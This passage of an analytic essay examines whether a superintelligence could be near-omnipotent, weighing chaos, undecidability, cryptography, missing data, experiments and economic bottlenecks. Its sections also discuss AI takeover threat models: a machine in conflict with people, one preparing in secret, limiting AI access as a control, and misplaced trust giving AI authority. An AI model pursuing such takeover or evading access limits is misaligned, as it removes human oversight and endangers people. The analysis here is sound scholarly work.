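Her assessment of AI progress has held up less well. In 2019 she described the best machines as far below people outside narrow fields such as chess, which is no longer true. She also expected generally intelligent AI to take many decades, if not centuries, and that now looks much less likely to be right.

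### From an advantage to omnipotence

This dispute takes its name from the third assumption Davis attributes to Bostrom, virtual omnipotence. In his account of Bostrom's scenarios, a superintelligence quickly acquires every technology and social skill, and outwits the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI answers that Bostrom never speaks of omnipotence, and that a decisive advantage would be enough.

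MIRI is right about the subjugation story, but Davis took his clearest evidence from the salvation story. In his 2014 book, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to virtually eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or at least to keep such disasters from ending humanity, for instance because people would also live on other planets. He also expects a single ruling superintelligence to end wars and technology races. An advantage over people, however decisive, would not stop a volcano from erupting. MIRI defends the claim that a machine could beat us but does not address the claim that it could solve our problems, which is where Davis found what he calls "messianic" benefits.

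*Comments* notes that Davis mostly describes virtual omnipotence and expects the reader to find it absurd, rather than arguing against it. The post argues on his behalf that there may be an upper limit to the resources and abilities one system can gather, since no government or company has ever taken over the whole world. It also gives Bostrom's answer that large organisations waste effort because their members have their own interests and leak secrets, while the parts of an AI might do neither.

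The careless version of the idea, which Davis attacks, is widespread. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying that superintelligent AI would be "something approaching absolute power". *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the physical limits of such a mind, begins by noting that people often assume, without saying so, that its power would be practically unbounded. MIRI's version is more careful, and critics should address that one.

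In *ASI as the New God*, Tevfik Uyar (2024) uses the term "technological omnipotence" for the unlimited power that people perceive in a device within a certain range of actions. His example is a cheap calculator. Nobody checks its answer when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, even if it has no brand name and nobody knows where it was made. He expects people to perceive such power in a superintelligence across every field, although he says it could not actually have unlimited power and could never create matter, for instance.

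Uyar's calculator is an example of trust, since people believe it is always right, though being right about multiplication gives it no control over anybody. He worries that this trust would spread to decisions. He imagines a superintelligence that has already cured several diseases and, during a terrible pandemic, proposes sacrificing a small part of the population to save millions. People who have stopped questioning it might agree. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". Virtual omnipotence, as Davis describes it, comes from the machine's own mind, whereas in Uyar's scenario people's mistaken belief that the machine is omnipotent gives it authority it would not otherwise have. He offers no evidence that people would go so far, and polls from 2026 show far more suspicion of AI than worship.

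The words in this dispute describe very different amounts of power, which form a ladder.

| Rung | What it allows | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Finding answers and designs that nobody else could find, provided that someone supplies the tools and acts on the results | The modest salvation story, in which AI speeds up science; each of Carlsmith's machines, taken singly |
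| Decisive advantage | Overcoming all opposition, while physics, materials and time still impose limits | Nearly every version of the subjugation story; Amodei's route to peace through military superiority |
| Virtual omnipotence | Solving practically any problem by being intelligent enough | The strong salvation story, in which disease, war, poverty and natural catastrophe all end |
| Omnipotence | Anything that is logically possible | Fiction, such as Asimov's computer that relights a dead universe |

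The best AI models are already on the first rung, as their results in mathematics show. Amodei's forecasts for medicine depend on AI at that level, along with millions of copies, working laboratories and about a decade of experiments, so they fall well short of the third rung. Altman's promise of "anything else" comes much closer to it. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires only a decisive advantage, but the machine they describe wins so easily that it belongs close to the third rung.

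The strong salvation story therefore requires a more powerful machine than the subjugation story does. To rule people, a machine has to be stronger than they are, but to cure every disease it has to master biology, which is no simpler for a machine that can outwit a government. Proof that thinking has limits would weaken the salvation story most. The subjugation story is weakest at the step from the first rung to the second, but a machine might take that step without becoming any cleverer, as Colossus did when the American government gave it control of the missiles.

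## What no intelligence could predict or compute

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment. If it could also do the calculations, it would see the future as plainly as the past. A real superintelligence would fall short of this if it could not measure the present exactly, if some calculations were impossible or took too long, or if the facts it needed were scattered among people who had never shared them.

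Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, focus on measurement. They assume a superintelligence whose speed, memory and thinking power are limited only by the laws of physics, so anything it can't do is also impossible for weaker minds. They call such a limit a low ceiling. If people are already close to the ceiling in some important skill, a superintelligence would gain little advantage there. AI Impacts, the research group behind the essay, also finds this argument in Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's work on long-term strategy.

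### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a simple example in which a ball bounces between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *g* between any two disks is 5 cm.

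Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by at least *d*/*R* radians, and the balls bounce off at twice that angle to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*gd*/*R* apart, which is 5*d* with these measurements. Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

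If someone knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of the next disk might miss it completely. The number of bounces that anyone can predict is

*n* = ln(*L*/*d*) / ln 5

where *d* is the uncertainty at the start and *L* is the uncertainty at the end. If a superintelligence built a camera a thousand times more precise, it would gain ln 1000 / ln 5, or about four more bounces. Another thousandfold improvement would gain it another four. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a similar formula for chaotic systems in general, in which the rate at which errors grow takes the place of ln 5.

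Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how many bounces of a pinball anyone could predict, because an object's position and speed cannot both be known exactly at the same time. Heninger puts this absolute limit at 12 bounces, which is too low. A steel pinball weighs about 80 grams, and for something that heavy the principle allows a precision of very roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times finer than an atom. But this raises the limit only to about 22 bounces, so his conclusion holds despite the very large error in his starting figure.

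In practice, other disturbances would spoil the forecast sooner. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) recounts a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, which found that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes the paths of ideal balls uncertain after six or seven collisions. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the paths of gas molecules uncertain after about fifty. To predict the motion any further, a forecaster would need to know where the people were standing and, for the gas, the positions of matter throughout the observable universe.

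### How people play pinball anyway

Some people are still extremely good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. In Beresford's *How to Play Pinball Ball Control*, UK champion Craig Pullen describes a trapped ball as the ideal situation. The Professional & Amateur Pinball Association also tells beginners to focus on keeping the ball under control and in play.

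Heninger concludes that chaos limits skill. Readers of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong objected that he had only shown a limit on predicting a ball that nobody touches. One said that the best players can go for days without losing a ball, and stop because they are tired. The 12-bounce limit on prediction has very little to do with how well they score.

The most detailed reply argues that quick corrections can replace prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers can hold it because they react even faster. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor vibrates its pivot quickly enough, and this requires no prediction. A pinball player who cares only about the score could also open the back of the machine and change the score directly, without predicting the ball's path.

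If chaos ruled out long-term plans, it would rule them out for people too. Farmers don't know when it will rain next summer, but they still plant crops, dig irrigation channels and store grain. People have found many ways to plan around what they can't predict, and nobody has shown that a more intelligent planner couldn't find many more.

Steering a chaotic system requires staying in contact with it, however. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader pointed out that such a system soon stops doing what you want if you lose the connection. Another controller that reacts faster can also cancel your influence, even if it is much less intelligent. The prisoner with a telephone can do far more than one who may send a single letter, because she can hear what went wrong and call again. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to limit what AI systems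 can access, since a machine that loses access has to rely on its forecasts, which chaos makes useless fairly soon.

### Hurricanes and the two-week limit

For decades, weather forecasters have worked with a limit of about two weeks on detailed forecasts. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), that figure comes from earlier work by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz's contribution was the "butterfly effect", in which a disturbance as small as a wing flap can eventually change the weather far away.

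In pinball, every thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by another four bounces. In the atmosphere, measuring ever smaller eddies extends the forecast by less each time, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. If the first improvement added a week, the second half a week, the third a quarter of a week, and so on, even an endless series of improvements would add no more than two weeks.

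Forecasts can still improve a lot before they reach that limit. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind model on storms from 2023 to 2025. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading conventional global model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes the gain as making three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, or about a decade of ordinary progress. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, September 2026) reported that the company's model was predicting storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the second season in a row.

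Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that for Hurricane Isaias that October, conventional models at first predicted a path to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. An extra day of warning is enough time to evacuate many more people. But an average error of 230 km is still too large for officials to know five days ahead which towns to evacuate. The model handles this uncertainty by producing up to 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm instead of one.

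AI has also raised doubts about how far ahead the weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports skilful predictions of past weather up to 33 days ahead, more than twice the usual limit. The method adjusts the starting data of an AI weather model until its predictions match what happened later. It can't be used to forecast next month's weather, because that weather hasn't happened yet. The result would still be important if it showed that slightly better knowledge of today's atmosphere was enough to forecast a month ahead.

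Vonich and Hakim (2026) report in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that adjusting the starting data cut one model's error over ten days by 86% on average. They got a similar improvement by keeping the original starting data and adjusting the model itself. When they gave the adjusted data to a second model, its error fell by at most 21%. Much of the 86% therefore seems to come from starting data that compensate for the first model's particular mistakes. Compensating for those mistakes would not help anyone know the real atmosphere better.

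Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models do not show the butterfly effect. The researchers trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. The models learn how those movements affect large weather systems on average, but do not reproduce the errors that grow from them. In tests of one family of models, the version that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

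A forecaster can therefore do better by ignoring detail, at least when predicting large weather systems. The limit on prediction remains, because the real atmosphere has the butterfly effect even though the models lack it, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues think theories of predictability should be re-examined. They also recall an older estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, but there are other ways to forecast from past data.

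### Problems that no program can always solve

A machine with exact data about the present could still be unable to work out what follows from it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable. Five years earlier, Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Both results apply to a superintelligence that runs on a computer, however fast.

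Ganguly combines these results with chaos and argues that no such machine can work out how far ahead it can predict in every possible chaotic system. His proof is only a sketch, and even a complete proof would not rule out a machine working this out for particular systems. Turing's theorem likewise doesn't prevent a programmer from seeing that a program which prints one line and then ends will stop, and a machine could be right about whether every program anyone has ever written stops without contradicting the theorem.

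The same caution applies to problems that a computer can solve in principle but might need longer than the age of the universe to finish. A standard example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 60 cities there are nearly 10⁸⁰ possible routes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every list. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Theorists measure difficulty by the worst case, and this case had enough regularity for their method to exploit.

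Most users also don't need a perfect answer. A delivery company will accept a route that is 1% too long, and computers can find such routes quickly. *The Structure of Opacity* uses chess to argue that some problems have no shortcut. One AI model learned to judge positions from a leading chess program and reached grandmaster level in fast games without looking ahead, but it remained weaker than that program, which does look ahead. This is good evidence that search helps but little evidence about limits on power, because the stronger of the two beats every human even though neither plays perfect chess.

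The essay acknowledges that the theorems concern the worst case, and that the world might contain only easier cases. It predicts that a superintelligence would still run into many problems without shortcuts, and would discover this mainly by looking for shortcuts and failing. That seems likely, but it is a guess about what remains to be found. When the essay was last revised, in May 2026, nobody had even proved that P differs from NP. Such a proof would confirm that a large family of apparently hard problems has no fast general method.

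### Proven limits and assumed ones

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that nobody can decipher a message without its key if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. More intelligence doesn't help, because every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. A superintelligence would have to steal the key or persuade somebody to hand it over.

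Such long keys are inconvenient, so almost all encryption relies on problems that experts believe, but haven't proved, to be hard. Lattice cryptography, for example, uses problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and governments are adopting it because they expect it to resist quantum computers. Its designers need typical cases to be hard, not just the worst ones, because every user's key has to be hard to break. For some lattice systems, mathematicians have proved that anyone who could break typical keys could also solve the hardest cases of a related problem. But that proof helps only if those cases really are hard, which is an assumption.

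On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an unreleased version of its AI model Claude. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026), a computer has checked the proofs. The attack is a method for quantum computers that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. For example, no computer could solve a problem of size 1,000 if it took 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. A quasi-polynomial method might take about 10³⁰ steps, which is still an enormous number but far smaller, and later improvements could reduce it further.

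A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two lattice standards the United States has adopted. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to keep moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

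An AI therefore showed that one family of problems was easier than people had thought, and in the same week strengthened the case that others were hard, without overturning any theorem. An objection to superintelligence that rests on Shannon's proof will remain sound, but one that rests on nobody having found a method could fail at any time, and machines that are good at mathematics make that more likely. Many confident claims about what AI could never do, such as the estimate of 10³⁰ years of weather records, have rested only on the lack of a known method.

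### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Some questions are hard because the necessary facts are missing. This is an old objection to central planning, in which a government decides what an economy should produce. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a mechanic knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge never reaches a planning office, and it changes before anyone could write it down.

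*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises a working paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the argument to AI. His main evidence is a competition in which 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. The teams had years of detailed data about those families, yet their models did only slightly better than chance. Because so many teams failed, it is more likely that the data did not contain the answers than that the teams' methods were to blame.

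Sunstein is less convincing when he doubts that AI will soon be able to predict a coin flip, because a machine with a high-speed camera could do much better than chance once the coin was in the air. Whether an event looks random can depend on the observer's instruments. Sunstein himself grants something similar, that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. He also expects AI to give useful probabilities where it can't give definite answers.

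Missing data are a weaker barrier than chaos, because people can collect more. A government that read everyone's messages and tracked every purchase would have much of what Hayek's planner lacked. But this knowledge would come from access to people's lives, and a more intelligent planner without that access would still not know about the mechanic's machine. The messages would also leave out some of the knowledge, because people lie to officials and often don't know what they want until they see the price.

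People also react to predictions about them. Brenner (2026) points out in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, but governments change their plans when they see what other governments are doing. He therefore expects political forecasts to remain less accurate than weather forecasts. These reactions make it harder for a machine to predict events correctly, but they could also allow it to influence them. If a trusted machine predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail.

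These objections count heavily against the idea that a superintelligence could run a whole economy from one office, which even Amodei doubts. They are much weaker when a company or a machine only has to earn money in that economy, because it can buy what it needs at market prices without knowing what determines them, as everyone else does.

### A small lead under the same ceiling

In June 1944, British and American forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Allies landed in Normandy on the 6th. German forecasters had few observations from the Atlantic and expected the bad weather to continue, so Field Marshal Rommel had gone home to Germany for his wife's birthday. Neither side could have forecast the weather for the 20th. The Allies could see a day or two further ahead than the Germans because they had better data rather than greater intelligence.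 They could use this advantage because they had thousands of ships.

A machine in conflict with people would be in a similar position. It would only have to predict the next few days better than its opponents, who are subject to the same chaos, rather than predict the next year. The impossibility of Laplace's intellect therefore matters little to the subjugation story, though chaos does make an easy victory less certain. If a plan had ten steps and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan would work about 35% of the time. The machine could improve those odds by correcting its mistakes, but a machine still preparing in secret, as in Bostrom's account, would risk exposure with every correction.

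These limits also don't rule out most promises in the salvation story, because those promises don't depend on long forecasts. A vaccine can prevent a disease without anyone knowing which molecule will meet which virus. A superintelligence couldn't tell a town in January which day in September a hurricane will arrive, but it might design houses that withstand it.

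## Whether thinking can replace experiments, materials and time

Even if a superintelligence designed houses to withstand hurricanes, somebody would still have to build them, and nobody would be sure the design worked until engineers had tested a wall or a storm had hit one of the houses. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a problem can be solved just by thinking about it cleverly enough.

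Kelly quotes a scenario popular among people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. Within hours, a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly imagines such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" happens the next day.

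He argues that no AI could discover how cells age by reading everything scientists have written, because they have not yet done most of the necessary experiments, and the processes in cells can't be sped up. He also claims that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This second claim is too strong, because in 1962 Murray Gell-Mann predicted a new particle, the omega-minus, from a pattern among the known ones. But physicists couldn't be sure he was right until an accelerator produced it two years later.

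The protein part of the scenario has partly come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the shapes of most natural proteins, which used to take months or years of laboratory work. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) explains why this problem suited AI so well. AlphaFold saved people many new experiments because it could learn from the correct answers that decades of earlier experiments had supplied. Folding also varies so little between species that researchers could combine data from all of them.

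Simulation might be another way to avoid waiting. Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium) that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run more slowly than the body. But scientists rarely need a complete simulation. AI weather models forecast large storms well without reproducing small eddies, and the United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without a test explosion since 1992, partly by simulating them. The nuclear simulations draw on data from more than a thousand earlier tests that helped physicists learn which details matter.

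Nobody knows yet whether thinking can replace experiments on living cells. Diving into Genetics and Genomics' *AI in pharma the wrong half is winning* describes a 2025 benchmark of five large AI models that predict how a cell responds to a change, such as the loss of a gene. Simple linear formulas did just as well. Simulated cells were still a poor substitute for real ones in 2025, though newer models may do better.

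### A century of thinking in an hour

MIRI's reply to Davis contains the best-known calculation supporting the argument from speed. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour (MIRI says roughly 115), about 2,700 years in a day and about 250,000 in three months. MIRI concludes that advances that would have taken us tens of thousands of years "can be ours by Tuesday".

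The arithmetic is correct for thinking, but MIRI applies it to "intellectual progress", which in most sciences also depends on experiments and observations. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, which would feel like 38 years to such a fast mind. Waiting a day for the result of an experiment would feel like 2,700 years. The mind could use that time to plan the next experiment extremely well, but it would probably run out of useful planning long before the result arrived.

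MIRI also compares the fast mind to a person who travels a thousand years into the past with any modern knowledge and technology they want, and who might well come to dominate that world. But this traveller brings ready-made technology. A traveller with only the knowledge would have to find ores, train smiths and build the tools that make other tools, and might not live long enough to finish a decent steam engine.

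MIRI concedes in a note that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, building it might matter more than thinking fast, and the AI would be easier to monitor. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the subjugation story, in which the machine starts inside a computer and wins easily. It is less of a problem for *AI 2027*, where governments let the machine build its factories in full view.

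### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who doubts that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, finds it equally implausible that it would add very little. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, or how much one more unit of something adds. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. For any task, he wants people to ask how much being smarter would help, how soon, and what would run out first. He names five things that could limit the returns to intelligence:

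- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems, such as three bodies that orbit one another, would remain unpredictable beyond a certain point.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and fears slow things down. Amodei thinks they have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
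- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and it takes a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information.

Some of these limits are firmer than others. Even the energy limit leaves plenty of room, because today's chips use millions of times more energy than the minimum. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of the others over time. It might invent laboratory methods that replace animal tests, help build a bigger accelerator, or make clinical trials cheaper and less bureaucratic.

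Amodei expects AI to go on improving itself, but he thinks the effect on the rest of science will shrink as other factors become the limit. Some critics think he is too cautious. A reader in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there are "0 ways to speed them up or circumvent them". By contrast, the economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* that human imperfections, institutions and laws will hold progress back more than Amodei thinks.

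Amodei can answer the reader even if there are ways around the limits, as long as they take time to find. Many of them start with more experiments. For example, a trial would be shorter if doctors could measure an early sign of recovery, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting to see who recovers. But researchers first have to show that the sign predicts recovery. Unless old samples and records already contain the answer, they have to measure the sign in patients and then wait to see who recovers. Shaywitz worked on such signs at the drug company Merck, and recalls that a team needed a lot of evidence before it would abandon a drug because of one. Regulators require even more before they accept such a sign as proof that a drug works.

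The first Covid vaccines support both Cowen and the reader. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in two days in January 2020, drawing on years of research on related viruses, and American regulators authorised it that December. Design took less than 1% of that time. The rest took eleven months instead of the usual several years because governments paid for factories in advance, companies overlapped the stages of testing, and the virus spread fast enough for trials to produce results quickly. People can remove a bottleneck when they want to badly enough, but here they did it mostly with money and changed procedures.

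### The largest possible speed-up

A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl made famous in the 1960s shows how much faster thinking can help. Suppose that a share *s* of a project's time goes on things other than thinking, and that an AI does the thinking *k* times faster. The project then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*.

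Developing a drug can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). If *s* were 0.8, an illustrative value, 12 of those years would go on laboratory work, manufacturing, trials and approval, and three on thinking. An AI that thinks ten times faster would shorten the programme to 12.3 years. One that thinks a million times faster would do the three years of thinking in about a minute and a half, but the programme would still take 12 years. The largest possible speed-up is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Amodei hopes that major discoveries in biology will come ten times faster. Faster thinking could achieve this only if at most a tenth of a project's original time went on anything other than thinking.

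The formula's main weakness is that it treats those 12 years as fixed. If better planning also cut them in half, the programme would take six years and the speed-up would be 2.5. The formula also measures only how long one drug takes, not how many drugs succeed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US regulator's rough figures for the three phases of human trials. About 70% of drugs get through Phase 1, which tests safety and dosage, 33% get through Phase 2, which tests whether the drug seems to work, and 25 to 30% get through Phase 3, which tests it on hundreds or thousands of patients. About one drug in 16 gets through all three. If an AI chose drugs so well that 66% of them passed Phase 2, twice as many would reach patients, even if every trial took as long as before.

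Shaywitz and his colleagues modelled improvements of equal size across drug development and found that better success rates, especially around Phase 2, would help the most, while more candidates would help less. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares AI drug design to a Ferrari in a queue for a slow toll booth, where it moves no faster than an old Toyota. A thousand new candidates from AI would only make the queue longer if nobody could tell which will work.

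### When thought and matter need each other

Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. Their paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, divides production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The physical part is whatever changes the world directly, such as an arm, an excavator's shovel or a teacher in a classroom. Intelligence makes those things less wasteful, but once they work as well as they physically can, more intelligence adds nothing. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation".

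They write total output *Y* as a combination of physical input *P* and intelligence input *I*:

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *τ* is the weight of the physical part, and *ρ* determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). The inputs are substitutes if this elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, meaning each is of limited use without the other.

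With equal weights and *ρ* = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P* + *I*). If *P* stays at 1, increasing intelligence from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1.82, and no further increase can raise it above 2. With *ρ* = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, the formula becomes *Y* = (*P* + *I*)/2, and output can grow without limit as intelligence increases.

| Intelligence *I*, with *P* = 1 | Output if the inputs are complements | Output if they are perfect substitutes |
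|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 500.5 |

The middle column is Amdahl's formula again. With *P* = 1, 2*I*/(1 + *I*) equals 1/(0.5 + 0.5/*I*), which is the speed-up of a project in which thinking takes half the time. The ceiling can disappear even when the inputs are imperfect substitutes. With an elasticity of 2, a hundred times as much intelligence raises output about thirtyfold.

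The disagreement about superintelligence and economic growth is therefore largely about the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs, meaning how easily one can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They use 0.6, an estimate for machines and workers in American factories, because machines are more like the physical input and workers more like intelligence. The analogy is rough, since factory workers also do physical work. With equal weights on the two inputs, an elasticity of 0.6 would limit output to about 2.8 times its original level.

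Their indirect evidence suggests complements, but some of it is weak. Computers became vastly cheaper, yet information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. American workers who used AI in late 2024 reported saving only 5.4% of their time. But that survey covered the chatbots of 2024, so it is weak evidence about agents that can finish a day's work by themselves.

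Drug research provides better evidence. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, explains in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that scientists became far more efficient at DNA sequencing, protein analysis and computational drug design, while the industry became less efficient at producing drugs. If these improvements could have replaced the rest of the work, the industry's efficiency should have risen. Scannell largely blames the decline on the gap between laboratory models of disease and real patients, though new drugs also have to compete with a growing number of effective older ones.

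Other cases suggest that virtual work can substitute for physical work. At the height of the pandemic, 60% of workers could do their jobs remotely, and video calls replaced many business trips. But pupils did worse in districts that taught them online. A single estimate of substitutability for the whole economy doesn't show these differences, and it could rise as people learn to do more physical tasks virtually.

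The ceiling also depends on *P* staying fixed. If *P* and *I* both grow tenfold, so does output. Kording and Marinescu have some reason to treat *P* as nearly fixed, because the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while America's stock of physical capital grows by about 3% a year. Robots could make *P* grow faster. Their average price fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed considerably.

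### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly enough

Mathematicians need almost nothing physical except computers, and two famous problems were solved in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster proved with heavy help from AI that this can happen even without such a force.

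Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. That total is close to MIRI's century in an hour, but the work is spread across many minds over almost four days instead of being done by one fast mind.

On 20 November, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the day after its release.

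Shaywitz cites Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, to explain such rapid progress. Koller says AI improves fastest when feedback is quick, accurate and cheap, as it is for a programmer whose computer immediately rejects faulty code. Lean likewise rejects faulty proofs immediately.

Even mathematics involves more than finding proofs. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines, and even the version of 76,000 lines posted five days later will take people a long time to absorb. The Navier–Stokes result also doesn't make anyone better at designing aircraft. It concerns the equations engineers use, but real air consists of molecules and never reaches infinite speed, so engineers can learn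 hardly anything about wings from the proof.

### Robots, which still drop things

Robots could supply some of the physical input that Kording and Marinescu's model treats as scarce. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model not designed mainly to move a body, but far below what these models achieve in mathematics. A simulation also leaves out some of the difficulties of real objects, such as worn joints and parts that stick together.

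A specialised system has done better on real production lines. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. This was a proof of concept with a narrow task. If each part were an independent attempt, the robot would have about a 36% chance of handling 25 in a row without a mistake, so someone would have to supervise it.

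Better robots would remove some delays from science as well as from factories. They could run a laboratory all night and repeat a procedure more consistently than a tired researcher. But a culture of human cells would not grow faster with a robot looking after it.

### Medicine, where the answer takes years

According to AIAIAI.FYI, as of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. These are three of the most advanced candidates.

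| Drug | Condition | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis, a skin disease | In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13% on a placebo | FDA decision expected in early 2027 |
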